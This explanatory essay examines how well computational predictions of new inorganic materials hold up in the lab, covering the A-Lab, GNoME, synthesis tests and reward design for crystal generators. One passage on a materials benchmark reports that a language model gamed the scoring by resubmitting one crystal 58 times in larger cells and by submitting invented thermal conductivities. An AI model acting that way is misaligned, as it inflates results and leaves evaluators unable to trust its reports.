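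The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, repeatedly formed intermediates that left little energy to drive the final reaction. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its attempts to make CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first route produced two intermediate phosphates, which would release only 8 meV/atom in forming the target. A different set of starting materials produced another intermediate that left 77 meV/atom for the final step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

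The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its 57 targets. One lay above the hull and lost out to more stable competitors, as the calculation predicted. Szymanski and colleagues attribute the other failures to these causes:

- Eleven targets had slow reactions, each with at least one step that released less than 50 meV/atom.
- One target lost a starting material to evaporation, which changed the composition of the sample.
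- One target, a phosphate, melted and turned into a glass.
- Three targets probably looked stable only because of errors in the calculations.

La₅Mn₅O₁₆ is one of the last three. Every attempt to make it produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that DFT wrongly places 120 meV/atom above the hull. With a realistic energy for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer be predicted to be stable.

A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a compound can't exist. Only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target, although most targets eventually formed. When people reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. The mineral dolomite makes up whole mountain ranges but doesn't readily grow in the laboratory, because misplaced calcium and magnesium atoms block further growth until they dissolve.

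Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relationship between decomposition energy and whether synthesis succeeded among the 57 targets. If that holds more widely, the hull is better suited to discarding candidates than to ranking the rest.

### A test of 34 listed compounds

Di Gianluca and colleagues drew their 34 targets from three lists of compounds in the Materials Project, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) and Alexandria. List A held compounds within 100 meV/atom of the hull in systems where nobody had reported a three-element compound. List B held compounds on the OQMD hull in systems with exactly one known three-element compound. The researchers expected that known compound to make the hull more reliable. List C held compounds on an Alexandria hull that the disorder classifier predicted to be ordered.

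The researchers made the samples by arc melting, in which an electric arc melts pieces of the elements together under argon. They flipped and remelted each sample three to five times, and held eight of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week to give the atoms time to reach their most stable positions. To identify the products, they compared each sample's X-ray diffraction pattern with calculated patterns for known compounds, predicted structures and disordered versions of both.

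| Outcome | Targets |
|---|---|
| The structure that a database predicted to be stable | 6 |
| Another ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered parent of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another solid solution | 1 |
| A mixture of other phases | 11 |
| Unresolved, but not the predicted structure | 4 |

Di Gianluca and colleagues count a target as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si met this standard, and each made up more than 90% of its sample by weight. Of the other three in the first row, YSnCu and ScCrC₂ were already known, and YAl₃Cu₂ is a new composition in a series with a known structure. Another target, YCoSi₃, formed a previously unreported ordered structure, but it was not the predicted one, and a 1974 study had already listed the composition.

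The success rate is 9% by the strict standard, 18% if known compounds also count, and 47% if the disordered parents count as well. Three of those parents could be the predicted structures. In two of them, the order in question is between iron and cobalt, which scatter X-rays almost identically, so the measurement can't show whether the crystal is ordered.

None of the 10 targets from List A formed an ordered structure at the target composition, compared with 3 of 16 from List B and 5 of 8 from List C. Three of those five compounds were already known, so List C's advantage is smaller for new compounds.

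Most of the identifiable phases in the 11 mixtures were known compounds. GdFeGe₃, for example, separated into three known phases, although its computed energy is below that of competing phases by 19 meV/atom in OQMD and 31 meV/atom in Alexandria. Either the hull was missing a competing phase, the energies were wrong, or temperature and reaction rates determined the outcome. Errors in the energies are common enough to matter, since 14 of the 31 targets listed in more than one database were below the hull in one and above it in another.

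Arc melting could have missed some compounds that another method would produce. It cools the sample quickly from a very hot liquid, which can preserve disorder. But two of the disordered samples still lacked the predicted order after a week at 1,000 °C, so fast cooling does not fully explain the disorder.

Di Gianluca and colleagues looked back over the 34 results and found that 11 targets combined a low predicted chance of disorder, an energy below the OQMD hull and dynamic stability, meaning that small movements of the atoms don't lower the energy. Eight of the 11 formed an ordered structure, and none of the other 23 did. This pattern comes from the same results it explains, so it needs to be tested on new compounds.

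### The A-Lab's claim and its correction

The A-Lab's results first appeared under a bolder title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). That version reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets were oxides, phosphates and similar compounds on or within 10 meV/atom of the Materials Project hull, and the team had cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's predictions.

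Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reexamined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the compounds were new. They looked most closely at 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help. For 24 of these, they found no evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known. In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the data too poorly to support any conclusion. Three products were already in the ICSD. Some products had more than one of these problems.

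In the predicted crystal of Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which would add a diffraction peak near 21°, but the measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide form a solid solution whose unit cell shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium. The sample's cell length, 4.203 Å, matches the length expected at three parts magnesium to one part nickel. The product therefore appears to be this solid solution, which chemists have studied for years.

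Five other products were compounds of lead, antimony and a third metal, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. They belong to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used, sometimes with tin in it. For the A-Lab's tin compound, the ordered and disordered crystals have almost identical diffraction patterns, so a good fit to the ordered pattern is weak evidence that the product was ordered.

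In their *Author Correction* of 2026, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After refitting the data by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and judged the other four inconclusive, so the current success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%. (The 36 products that Leeman and colleagues examined were a different selection.) The corrected paper counts partially disordered versions of a target as successes.

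Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published plots, and they don't present their own fits as definitive. But their criticism about novelty largely prevailed. The 63% measures how often the robots produced something with the target's composition and basic structure. That is a respectable result for an automated laboratory, but it can't be used as the share of predicted new materials that turn out to be real.

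### Why the success rates differ so much

The highest success rate comes from a much narrower search. Gautier, Zhang and colleagues (2015), whose work Di Gianluca and colleagues summarize, considered only compounds of three elements in equal amounts with 18 valence electrons per formula unit, a family chemists understand well. They tried to make 16 previously unreported compounds that they had predicted to be stable, and 15 formed in the predicted ordered structure.

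Narayan, Rubeck and colleagues (2015), in *Computational and experimental investigation for new transition metal selenides and sulfides*, searched 27 systems in which the ICSD listed no three-element compound and found 24 candidates on the convex hull or within 100 meV/atom of it. Three closely resembled known compounds that the ICSD lacked, and the team skipped others that seemed unlikely to be magnetic. The team attempted 15, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues. They heated powders in sealed tubes, passed a reactive sulfur-bearing gas over some samples and grew some as thin films. None of the 15 formed, and the products were mostly two-element compounds.

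This result does not strongly contradict the calculations. Narayan and colleagues had chosen a generous cutoff to avoid missing real compounds, and they estimated that only 5% to 10% of the candidates below it would be stable. If each of the 15 had that chance independently, the probability of no successes would be between 21% and 46%. LaFeSe₂ is harder to explain, because it didn't form even though its computed energy was 176 meV/atom below the hull. The team concluded that these systems might contain no new stable compounds, that they might contain structures the search didn't consider, or that the synthesis methods might have been unsuitable.

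Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, selected 24 oxides with a model trained to predict whether a compound can be made, and tried one recipe for each. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, so the team couldn't analyse them. Of the other 16, seven contained the target, two contained a different structure with the same composition, and seven failed. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, six of the seven successes had been reported before. The seventh, Y₂MnFeO₆, made up 3.3% of its sample. In an earlier trial, Prein and colleagues had selected nine candidates by composition alone, and none formed.

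| Test | Targets | Method | Successes by the team's own definition | New compounds in the predicted ordered structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | One well-understood family | Arc melting and annealing | 15 of 16 | 15 |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Air-stable compounds near the hull | Robotic furnace, several recipes per target | 36 of 57 | 0, according to Leeman and colleagues |
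| Prein and colleagues | Oxides that a model rated as makeable | Furnace, one recipe per target | 7 of 16 | 1 at most |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | Compounds of metals and related elements in three databases | Arc melting, some annealing | 3 of 34 | 3 |
| Narayan and colleagues | Systems with no listed three-element compound | Sealed tubes, gas flow, thin films | 0 of 15 | 0 |

The choice of compounds seems to matter most. Gautier's team and Di Gianluca's both used arc melting, but by the same strict definition, Gautier's team succeeded 15 times in 16 and Di Gianluca's 3 times in 34. Gautier's team built their own hulls, with hypothetical competitors modelled on related compounds, and aimed for large margins. The six products they obtained without impurities lay at least 130 meV/atom below their competitors, about five times the median margin of the eight targets that formed in the later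 test. Most of their 15 products also have a low predicted chance of disorder.

At the other extreme, List A and Narayan's search both targeted systems with no reported three-element compounds, and none of their 25 combined attempts succeeded. A system may have no reported compounds of this kind because nobody has explored it, or because earlier chemists looked and found none. A search for novelty that favours gaps in the databases will pick up both kinds of system.

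Method also clearly affects the success rate, although none of these tests isolates its effect. The A-Lab could try several recipes for each target, whereas Prein's team tried one. With only one recipe per target, the A-Lab's rate would probably have been much lower. The rate also depends on whether disordered products, known compounds and traces in a mixture count as successes, so an average of the five rates would not be meaningful.

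### GNoME's 736 matches

The best laboratory evidence for GNoME comes from chemists who weren't testing it. They kept making new crystals after Merchant and colleagues took their database snapshots in March 2021, and 736 structures in the ICSD matched ones GNoME had found independently. So many matches in both composition and structure are very unlikely to be chance. The search therefore finds real compounds that were missing from its starting data, and selecting for low computed energy helped it find them.

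The 736 matches don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of GNoME's other predictions chemists tried and failed to make. If chemists had attempted 800 of the predicted compounds, the rate would be 92%. With 20,000 attempts, it would be under 4%. Dividing 736 by all 381,000 predictions gives 0.2%, but that isn't a success rate either, since chemists have never attempted most of them.

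Databases seldom include failed syntheses, so the success rate for predicted compounds would be hard to recover. Even a complete record would cover only the compounds chemists chose to attempt. Those probably resemble known materials more closely than the other predicted compounds do, so their success rate could be far higher than the rate for the rest.

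## Why a stable compound need not be a useful one

A compound can form as predicted and still have no use. The energy above the hull contains no term for function, cost, availability or safety. An iron oxide and an osmium oxide at the same distance from the hull get the same score, although osmium is one of the rarest metals. One of the ten GNoME entries that Cheetham and Seshadri drew at random contains intensely radioactive actinium and highly poisonous thallium.

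### More than 40,000 radioactive entries

Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 entries in GNoME's list that contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which don't occur in usable quantities in nature. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list.

Actinium alone accounts for about 6,750 entries. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium's longest-lived isotope, which has a half-life of 22 years. Researchers have studied actinium for cancer treatment, but its ionic compounds have no industrial applications. Cheetham and Seshadri consider a prediction such as AcPO₃ impractical, and not very novel because the few known ionic actinium compounds have the same structures as the corresponding lanthanum compounds.

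DFT ignores radioactive decay, so AcPO₃ can look as stable as a lanthanum compound. GNoME's search probably produced more such entries because Merchant and colleagues removed the penalty on rare substitutions, which had limited the use of uncommon elements.

This is the easiest of GNoME's problems to fix, since a filter on element names would remove all 41,667 entries and leave about 343,000. Cheetham and Seshadri mainly ask for the first group to be removed. The case for removing the second is less clear, because some plutonium compounds are used as nuclear fuel.

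### When a compound becomes a material

Google DeepMind's post announcing GNoME's results, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), described 380,000 of the crystals as stable materials "that could power future technologies". Cheetham and Seshadri reply that none of these is a material yet, because nobody has demonstrated a function for any of them. They also point out that GNoME doesn't search for polymers, glasses or composites, which are materials too.

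Part of this dispute is over the word "materials", which the Materials Project also uses for all its entries, including those that nobody has made. The two sides agree more on substance than the announcement suggests. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who has since left DeepMind, told Nature in 2025 that GNoME's main purpose is to point to promising compounds that need further investigation.

Cheetham and Seshadri's claim that no entry has a demonstrated function is slightly too strong. Merchant and colleagues illustrate six of the compounds that chemists made independently of GNoME. These include Li₄MgGe₂S₇, an optical crystal for infrared light, Mo₅GeB₂, a superconductor, and a silicate that emits blue light for LEDs when chemists add europium. These are materials by either side's definition, but the chemists who made them found the functions. Their low energy above the hull did not indicate those functions,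 and a calculation on the pure silicate would leave out the europium that produces the light.

### What GNoME's application lists count

Merchant and colleagues also searched their crystals for materials suited to particular applications. They found about 52,000 layered compounds, compared with about 1,000 known before, and 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, 25 times as many as an earlier study had found. They also found 15 new candidates for battery cathodes among oxides of lithium and manganese.

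The test for layered compounds is geometric. A program treats two atoms as bonded if the distance between them is at most the sum of their radii plus 0.45 Å, then checks whether the bonded atoms form separate sheets. Graphite would pass, and a single sheet of graphite is graphene, which has remarkable electrical and mechanical properties. But the test doesn't calculate those properties, so the main thing the 52,000 compounds share with graphite is a layered structure.

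The 528 lithium conductors are candidates for solid electrolytes, which must let lithium ions through while blocking electrons. The screen excludes transition metals and filters for lithium content, stability against a lithium-metal anode, and a wide band gap, which means that few electrons can move. These filters mostly remove unsuitable compounds and do not measure conductivity. Public reports of anyone making one of the 528 compounds and measuring its conductivity are hard to find.

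### Why good lithium conductors tend to break down

Cheetham and Seshadri call the proposed conductors encouraging but object that they contain soft anions. These are large negative ions, such as iodide and telluride, whose outer electrons shift easily. The four compounds that Merchant and colleagues name in one test of their simulations also contain soft anions, formed by sulfur, selenium, phosphorus or arsenic, and none contains oxygen or fluorine.

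A soft anion attracts lithium ions only weakly, so they can hop easily from one position to the next. But it also holds its own electrons weakly and tends to lose them at the high voltage of a battery's cathode, which decomposes the electrolyte. The sulfide Li₃PS₄, for example, breaks down at 3 volts in the calculations described earlier. Hard anions such as oxide and fluoride keep their electrons but bind lithium strongly, so their compounds usually conduct it poorly. A filter for stability against lithium metal doesn't rule out compounds that decompose at the cathode, because it tests the low-voltage end of the battery.

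Cheetham and Seshadri go too far in concluding that soft-anion compounds are "somewhat pointless" as solid electrolytes, since battery researchers work extensively with sulfides and can coat the electrodes to limit reactions with the electrolyte. A team at the University of Liverpool used AI to help find Li₇Si₂S₇I, which contains both sulfide and iodide, and then made it. According to The Engineer's *Liverpool team uses AI for battery breakthrough*, the team reports that the compound conducts well enough to replace the liquid electrolytes in current lithium-ion batteries. It didn't come from GNoME's list, but it shows that an AI-assisted search can lead to a soft-anion conductor that works in the laboratory. However, soft-anion compounds are expected to conduct well, and the harder requirement for them is surviving next to a high-voltage cathode.

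### A computed property is a second proxy

Researchers can compute the desired function as well as the stability. Chiavazzo (2024) describes a screen of GNoME's list that uses machine learning to predict cathode voltage, band gap and how efficiently a crystal could turn heat into electricity. Classifiers first select the crystals for which these predictions should be more accurate. This is a sensible guard against the extremal Goodhart effect, but each predicted property is still a proxy with its own errors.

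These errors matter more when the desired property is rare. Suppose that one stable crystal in 100 is a good conductor, and that a computed test gives the right answer 95% of the time for good and bad conductors alike. Of 10,000 crystals, 95 good conductors and 495 bad ones would pass, so only 16% of those that passed would be good conductors. The test would still be well worth running before any laboratory work, because a crystal that passed would be about 16 times as likely to be a good conductor as one chosen at random.

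A property can also be computed accurately under the wrong conditions. Merchant and colleagues class a crystal as a superionic conductor if its simulated conductivity exceeds about 101 mS/cm at 1,000 K, because ions move too rarely at room temperature for a short simulation to capture. How far the conductivity falls on cooling depends on the energy barrier E that an ion must cross to hop:

σ ∝ (1/T) exp(−E/kT)

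Two crystals at the threshold would get the same score at 1,000 K, but at 300 K one with a barrier of 0.2 eV would conduct about 1.5 mS/cm and one with a barrier of 0.4 eV would conduct less than 0.01 mS/cm. The simulations can also miss good conductors, because they use crystals with no missing atoms, and vacancies often help ions move.

Even a compound that chemists have already made may not be useful. Researchers from Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology used DFT to calculate how strongly carbon dioxide binds to more than 8,000 experimentally reported metal–organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals that can trap gases. They trained a model on the results and identified more than 100 MOFs that might capture carbon dioxide from air. Berend Smit, a computational chemist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told Nature that these candidates are not viable for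 that purpose.

Computed properties have also led to successes. Nature reports that researchers used DFT to predict very strong magnets and new superconductors that laboratories later made. Using a computed property as a second proxy can therefore bring a search closer to its goal, as long as somebody eventually measures the property.

### Language models that search for dielectrics

Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether language models can find compounds with several useful properties at once. The company works on new semiconductor materials, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which newer versions had replaced by December 2026.

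The task is to find better dielectrics, the insulating materials inside chips. Stacking memory directly on top of logic would save energy, but existing dielectrics conduct heat too poorly to keep the stack cool. A candidate must have a thermal conductivity above 20 W/(m·K) and a dielectric constant below 10. It must also meet minimum stiffness values and be dynamically stable.

The models found more than 500 previously unknown compounds in runs of 30 to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes). Each model also had to propose a recipe for making its compounds as thin films. A language model graded the recipes against criteria written by specialists in thin-film deposition, who also reviewed the grading.

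| Model | Compounds found per run | Recipes with critical flaws | Plausible recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 81% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 96% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 88% | 0 |

Only one recipe in the whole benchmark was plausible, and the company is trying to carry it out. The most common flaw was that the recipe had no reasonable way to form the desired phase. The result measures how well the models write recipes, so a specialist might find a route where the models failed. It also covers only thin films, and some of the compounds might be easier to make as powders. But a chip needs its dielectric as a film, so a compound that nobody can deposit is no use there, whatever its computed properties.

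Some models also exploited the scoring. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same crystal 58 times by describing it with ever larger repeating cells, which the novelty check treated as different. In another, it made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivities, although the instructions called for measured values and the grader would recompute them. It also worked through a series of hydrogenated carbon films that a chemist would probably count as one discovery. The films differed in their number of layers, and the model noted that each new composition would add another high-scoring candidate.

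### What the list and its calculations are good for

The best argument for GNoME's list is that it gives other researchers a place to start. Those looking for conductors or magnets should waste less effort screening compounds near the hull than screening arbitrary formulas. DeepMind told Nature that GNoME's structures had helped guide the synthesis of several previously unknown caesium compounds, which might be of interest for optoelectronics and energy storage.

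A search can also start from compounds that chemists have already made. *Novel fast Li-ion conductors for solid-state electrolytes from first-principles* (2026) describes a search of more than 30,000 experimental structures that contain lithium. Structural filters reduced these to about 1,500, and simulations identified 132 in which lithium moves quickly. Of these, 77 were already known as lithium-ion conductors, which suggests that the method works. The other 55 are attractive candidates because somebody has already made them. GNoME's list can offer more unfamiliar compounds, but most of them need a synthesis route before anyone can measure their properties.

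GNoME's calculations have a second use that doesn't depend on whether anyone can make the crystals. Each time DFT relaxes a structure, it computes the energy and the forces on the atoms at every step. Merchant and colleagues used this data to train a general-purpose machine-learned potential. They tested it at 1,000 K on a compound of barium, lithium, silicon and selenium that it hadn't been trained on. It predicted the forces more accurately than a model trained on hundreds of structures of that compound at 400 K.

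The potential can simulate about 12 nanoseconds of motion per day in a 50-atom system on one processor, whereas routine DFT simulations cover only hundreds of picoseconds. This makes it practical to screen many more compounds for ion conduction. Even a crystal that could not exist can be useful training data, because the potential learns how forces depend on the arrangement of atoms. Accuracy improved when the team took more samples from the first relaxation steps, where the atoms were still far from their stable positions.

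Other groups may benefit less from this data, because Merchant and colleagues promised to release the stable structures but didn't mention the relaxation steps. But researchers elsewhere have built their own general potentials. *Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials are Ready for Solid Ion Conductors* (2025) compares several of these on lithium conductors and finds that MatterSim performed best on every measure.

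### How researchers judged the results in late 2026

Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on graphene, said at a recent forum that AI materials discovery had been very active for five or six years but had produced no major breakthrough. Zhan (2026) reports this in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily, in *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* ("Will AI replace scientists in finding new materials?"). Novoselov thinks many people in the field are still exploring the next generation of models.

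Others see more progress, particularly in improving known kinds of material. A Northwestern University professor told the newspaper that developing an alloy once took perhaps 20 years and might now take six months to three years. This doesn't contradict Novoselov, since a faster way to balance an alloy's strength against its cost is valuable without being a breakthrough. Developing an alloy also differs from listing new crystals because the engineers know from the start what the alloy is for.

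Turning a compound into a product takes 10 to 20 years, according to Zhang Zengzhi, secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society, so GNoME's 2023 predictions have had little time to lead to products and are difficult to judge this early. But time alone won't remove the difficulty of making the compounds. Khan (2026), in *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery*, observes that plausible compounds have become easy to propose but are still hard to make. Krause (2026), in *New materials can cost 10 years and up to $100 million*, estimates the cost of the whole process, though as head of the AI-materials company Radical AI he has a commercial interest in the problem.

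Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that scarce data and the complexity of synthesis make deep chemical insight essential. Jürgen Caro of the University of Hannover told Guangming Daily that chemists already have more than 100,000 MOFs, and that the important task is to make the existing ones withstand moisture and impurities and remain reusable.

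## What happens when stability becomes a direct reward

GNoME uses a stability test to filter crystals proposed by substitution rules. Reinforcement learning uses a similar test to change which crystals a generator proposes. If the test has a flaw, a filter can only let through flawed candidates that are already in the pool, but training can make the generator produce more of them. Prakash and colleagues kept an unusually complete record of this process, including the versions of their reward that failed.

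### How the training loop works

The generator, OMatG, starts with atoms in random positions and no elements assigned. As it moves the atoms and adjusts the cell, it assigns each atom an element by drawing at random from probabilities that a neural network predicts. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The generator produces four groups of 16 crystals. The crystals in a group start from the same random arrangement and diverge by chance.
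2. A machine-learned potential called UMA relaxes each crystal.
3. A program calculates a reward for each relaxed crystal.
4. The program adjusts the network so that the choices behind above-average crystals become more likely and those behind below-average crystals become less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on the crystal's advantage,

A = (r − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

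where r is the crystal's own reward. A crystal therefore gets credit for scoring better than the rest of its group, even if the whole group is poor. A full run takes 750 rounds, or 48,000 crystals, and about eight hours on one graphics processor.

### Rewarding hull energy alone

The simplest reward is −E_hull, which Cao and Wang used to tune CrystalFormer. This tuning raised the share of crystals within 100 meV/atom of the hull from 44.7% to 73.4%. Relaxing the original generator's crystals raised the share to 57.8% without any tuning. The rest of the gain required larger changes than relaxation can make, such as different elements.

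They warn that a faulty reward could favour crystals that score well but fail in DFT calculations or in the laboratory. In another experiment, they rewarded the product of a crystal's band gap and its dielectric constant. The product rose mainly through wider band gaps, perhaps because the model that predicts dielectric constants was trained on few high values. Of the 26 compounds they list after DFT checks, only two were absent from the generator's training data.

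Stability can also dominate a mixed reward. *SVGym (SciVerseGym)* (2026), a training environment for crystal discovery, gives stability 80% of the weight by default, with 10% each for abundance and novelty. The abundance score favours light elements, so it would rate beryllium above iron, even though iron is far more common. The paper describes this reward as a reference objective for benchmarking, not a universal design target.

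### How each guard led to another exploit

Prakash and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for training that raises the score without producing better materials. Their earliest reward favoured crystals whose atoms moved little during relaxation. The generator produced crystals whose atoms barely moved but whose energies were implausible, because the distance an atom moves does not indicate how stable the resulting crystal is.

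They then rewarded low formation energy. After 350 rounds, the median formation energy was −2.31 eV/atom, but the median crystal lay 1.08 eV/atom above the hull. The share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, and the share containing ytterbium rose from 1% to 73%. These fluorides are strongly bound, but other combinations of the same elements are more strongly bound.

Switching to hull energy fixed this, but the new reward had no upper limit, so a crystal earned more the further it fell below the hull. Training moved the generator towards compounds of lithium and oxygen that UMA wrongly places far below the hull, in a region with few competing phases. Prakash and colleagues removed the incentive by clipping the stability term:

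r_stab = −clip(E_hull, 0, 1)

A crystal on or below the hull now scores 0, and the score falls to −1 at 1 eV/atom above it. A crystal with an impossibly low energy therefore scores no higher than one on the hull.

The generator then drifted towards sparse hulls, those built from few reference phases, where a low hull distance is easy to reach. In a run that also kept a small reward for geometry, it produced many compounds containing only oxygen and fluorine, such as F₁₇O₃, and the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 11% to 59%. The problem this time was the sparse hull, which has only six reference phases near F₁₇O₃, and not the potential. DFT puts the compound 86 meV/atom above the hull, close to UMA's prediction of 73.

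Penalizing departures from the original generator, as Cao and Wang did, didn't stop the drift towards fluorine. With a weak penalty on changing the choice of elements, the fluorine share still rose from 12% to 60%. Prakash and colleagues instead assigned an advantage of zero to any crystal whose chemical system had fewer than 12 reference phases within 1 meV/atom of the hull, and left it out of its group's average. The fluorine share then fell from 12% to 7%.

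Giving crystals on sparse hulls an advantage of zero favors them over crystals with negative advantages. Suppose three crystals on well-referenced hulls score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a fourth lies on a sparse hull. The three get advantages of about +1.2, 0 and −1.2, and the fourth gets 0. Training makes the crystal that scored 0.1 less likely, but it never lowers the likelihood of a crystal on a sparse hull in this way. Over a full run with this rule, the share of crystals on sparse hulls rose from 19% to 58%.

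Almost all of the growth came from pure elements packed into new cells. For example, magnesium atoms normally stack in a hexagonal pattern, but the generator produced magnesium with a face-centred cubic pattern. This packing has nearly the same energy as ordinary magnesium, so it counts as metastable. It can also pass the novelty check, and a generator can make many such packings by varying the cell. The fault lies in the novelty check, which accepts a rearranged metal as a new material. The energies can again be right. For one 12-atom packing of copper, DFT gives 3 meV/atom above the hull and UMA gives 7.

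With this exploit unpatched, the mSUN rate (the share of crystals that are metastable, unique and novel) rose from 13.4% to 37.6% on LeMat-GenBench. Crystals of a single element made up 53.5% of those that passed. MatterGen's evaluation code also accepted 16 of 20 such packings, so the problem extends beyond one benchmark.

The last guard gives every single-element crystal the worst stability score, −1. With it, the mSUN rate reached 45.5%, and single elements made up 0.4% of the passing crystals.

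### What the final reward contains

The complete reward is

r = −1 + c_occ(r_stab + r_creat + 1) + 0.4 r_mmd

The term r_creat is 1 for a crystal that is both unique and novel and 0 for one that is neither, with partial credit in between. The factor c_occ discounts repeated compositions within a group of 16. It is 1 if up to three crystals share a composition, then falls steadily to 0 at six. The term r_mmd is a bonus of up to 1 for crystals that bring the batch's mix of compositions closer to that of the training data.

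A unique and novel compound 50 meV/atom above the hull scores 0.95 before the bonus. If five crystals in its group share its composition, c_occ is one third and the score drops to −0.35. Single elements get the worst stability score. So do crystals more than 100 meV/atom below the hull, because Prakash and colleagues treat such a low value as a failure of the potential.

Several terms in the reward come from earlier systems. The stability and novelty terms follow Chemeleon2, a generator that Park and Walsh (2025) describe in *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*. To separate the reward's effect from the generator's, Prakash and colleagues also trained Chemeleon2 with their own reward. The last column of the table is calculated from their results and leaves out crystals on sparse hulls.

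| Run | mSUN rate | Single elements among passing crystals | Sparse hulls among passing crystals | mSUN rate, well-referenced hulls only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMatG before reinforcement learning | 13.4% | 2.1% | 21.7% | 10.5% |
| OMatG without the single-element guard | 37.6% | 53.5% | 63.4% | 13.7% |
| OMatG with the final reward | 45.5% | 0.4% | 23.5% | 34.8% |
| OMatG with a penalty for all sparse hulls | 33.6% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
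| Chemeleon2 with its own reward | 36.6% | 1.0% | 7.9% | 33.7% |
| Chemeleon2 with the final reward | 43.7% | 0% | 2.1% | 42.8% |

Without the single-element guard, the rate nearly tripled, but on well-referenced hulls it rose only from 10.5% to 13.7%, so most of the apparent improvement was an artefact. The final reward raised the rate on those hulls to 34.8%.

Almost a quarter of the crystals in the final passing set are still on sparse hulls, because the reward withholds credit for these crystals but doesn't penalize them. The share is close to the original generator's, but the number rose from about 73 to 267 per 2,500. Penalizing them all nearly eliminates them and lowers the mSUN rate to 33.6%. Crystals on sparse hulls make up about four fifths of that loss, so the stricter rule removes few crystals whose stability can be properly assessed with the benchmark. But it also discourages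 exploration of chemical systems that may contain undiscovered real compounds. Prakash and colleagues chose only to withhold credit because they consider stability claims on sparse hulls unreliable, not necessarily wrong.

### How much the generator improved

The benchmark and the reward share some components, including the hull reference data and UMA, one of the benchmark's three potentials. Both also include uniqueness and novelty. But the mSUN rate still reached 39.3% without the r_creat term, so about 80% of the gain didn't depend on rewarding those two qualities directly.

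Choosing the elements seems to matter most. In a control run, training could change only the atoms' positions and the cell, while the original generator supplied the compositions. The mSUN rate fell to 9.8% after training. The comparison is imperfect because the control's reward contained only the stability term.

Other measures didn't improve. The number of crystals that were unique, novel and strictly on or below the hull was 8 out of 2,500 before training and 7 afterwards. The reward provides little incentive to reach the hull, since moving a crystal there from 100 meV/atom above it adds only 0.1, while being unique and novel can add as much as 1. The share of crystals that passed the benchmark's basic structural checks also fell, from 94.1% to 69.8%.

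### What the DFT check confirms

Prakash and colleagues used DFT to check 67 crystals on well-referenced hulls. For 63 of them, DFT and UMA agreed on whether the crystal was within 100 meV/atom of the hull, and the average difference was 16 meV/atom. This is good evidence that the gains don't come mainly from errors in the potential.

It is weaker evidence about the final generator, which produced only 22 of the 67 crystals. DFT agreed with UMA on 20 of the 22. Both methods found 19 to be metastable and placed the other, Co₁₀Ho, outside the limit, at 101 meV/atom with UMA and 283 with DFT. Nine of the 22 had fewer than 12 reference phases near the DFT hull, although they had passed that threshold on the UMA hull. Whether a hull counts as well-referenced can therefore depend on the energies used to build it.

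On sparse hulls, DFT agreed with UMA for 19 of 21 crystals. This supports UMA's energies but not the stability claims, because the DFT hull is missing the same competing phases as the UMA hull.

Even on a complete hull, this check would confirm only the proxy, computed stability, because DFT computes the same quantity that the potential estimates. It doesn't show how to synthesize the material or whether the material has a use.

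In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) measured how well hull energy predicts synthesis. They paired structures that chemists have reported making with structures that have the same number of atoms but exist only as calculations. Choosing the structure nearer the hull identified the synthesized one in 74.4% of 2,989 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 86.8% for a model trained on the experimental record. Some of the computed structures may be makeable, so the test measures agreement with what chemists have made so far. It still shows that a generator could reproduce DFT's hull distances exactly and leave much unknown about which structures can be synthesized.

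The 22 crystals also suggest a problem that none of the guards address. Seven of them, including LuSmY₃ and ErNd₇SmTm, contain only rare-earth metals (plus actinium in one case), so they are prone to site disorder. Prakash and colleagues chose the sample to cover different numbers of elements, so it can't show how common these compounds are in the full output.

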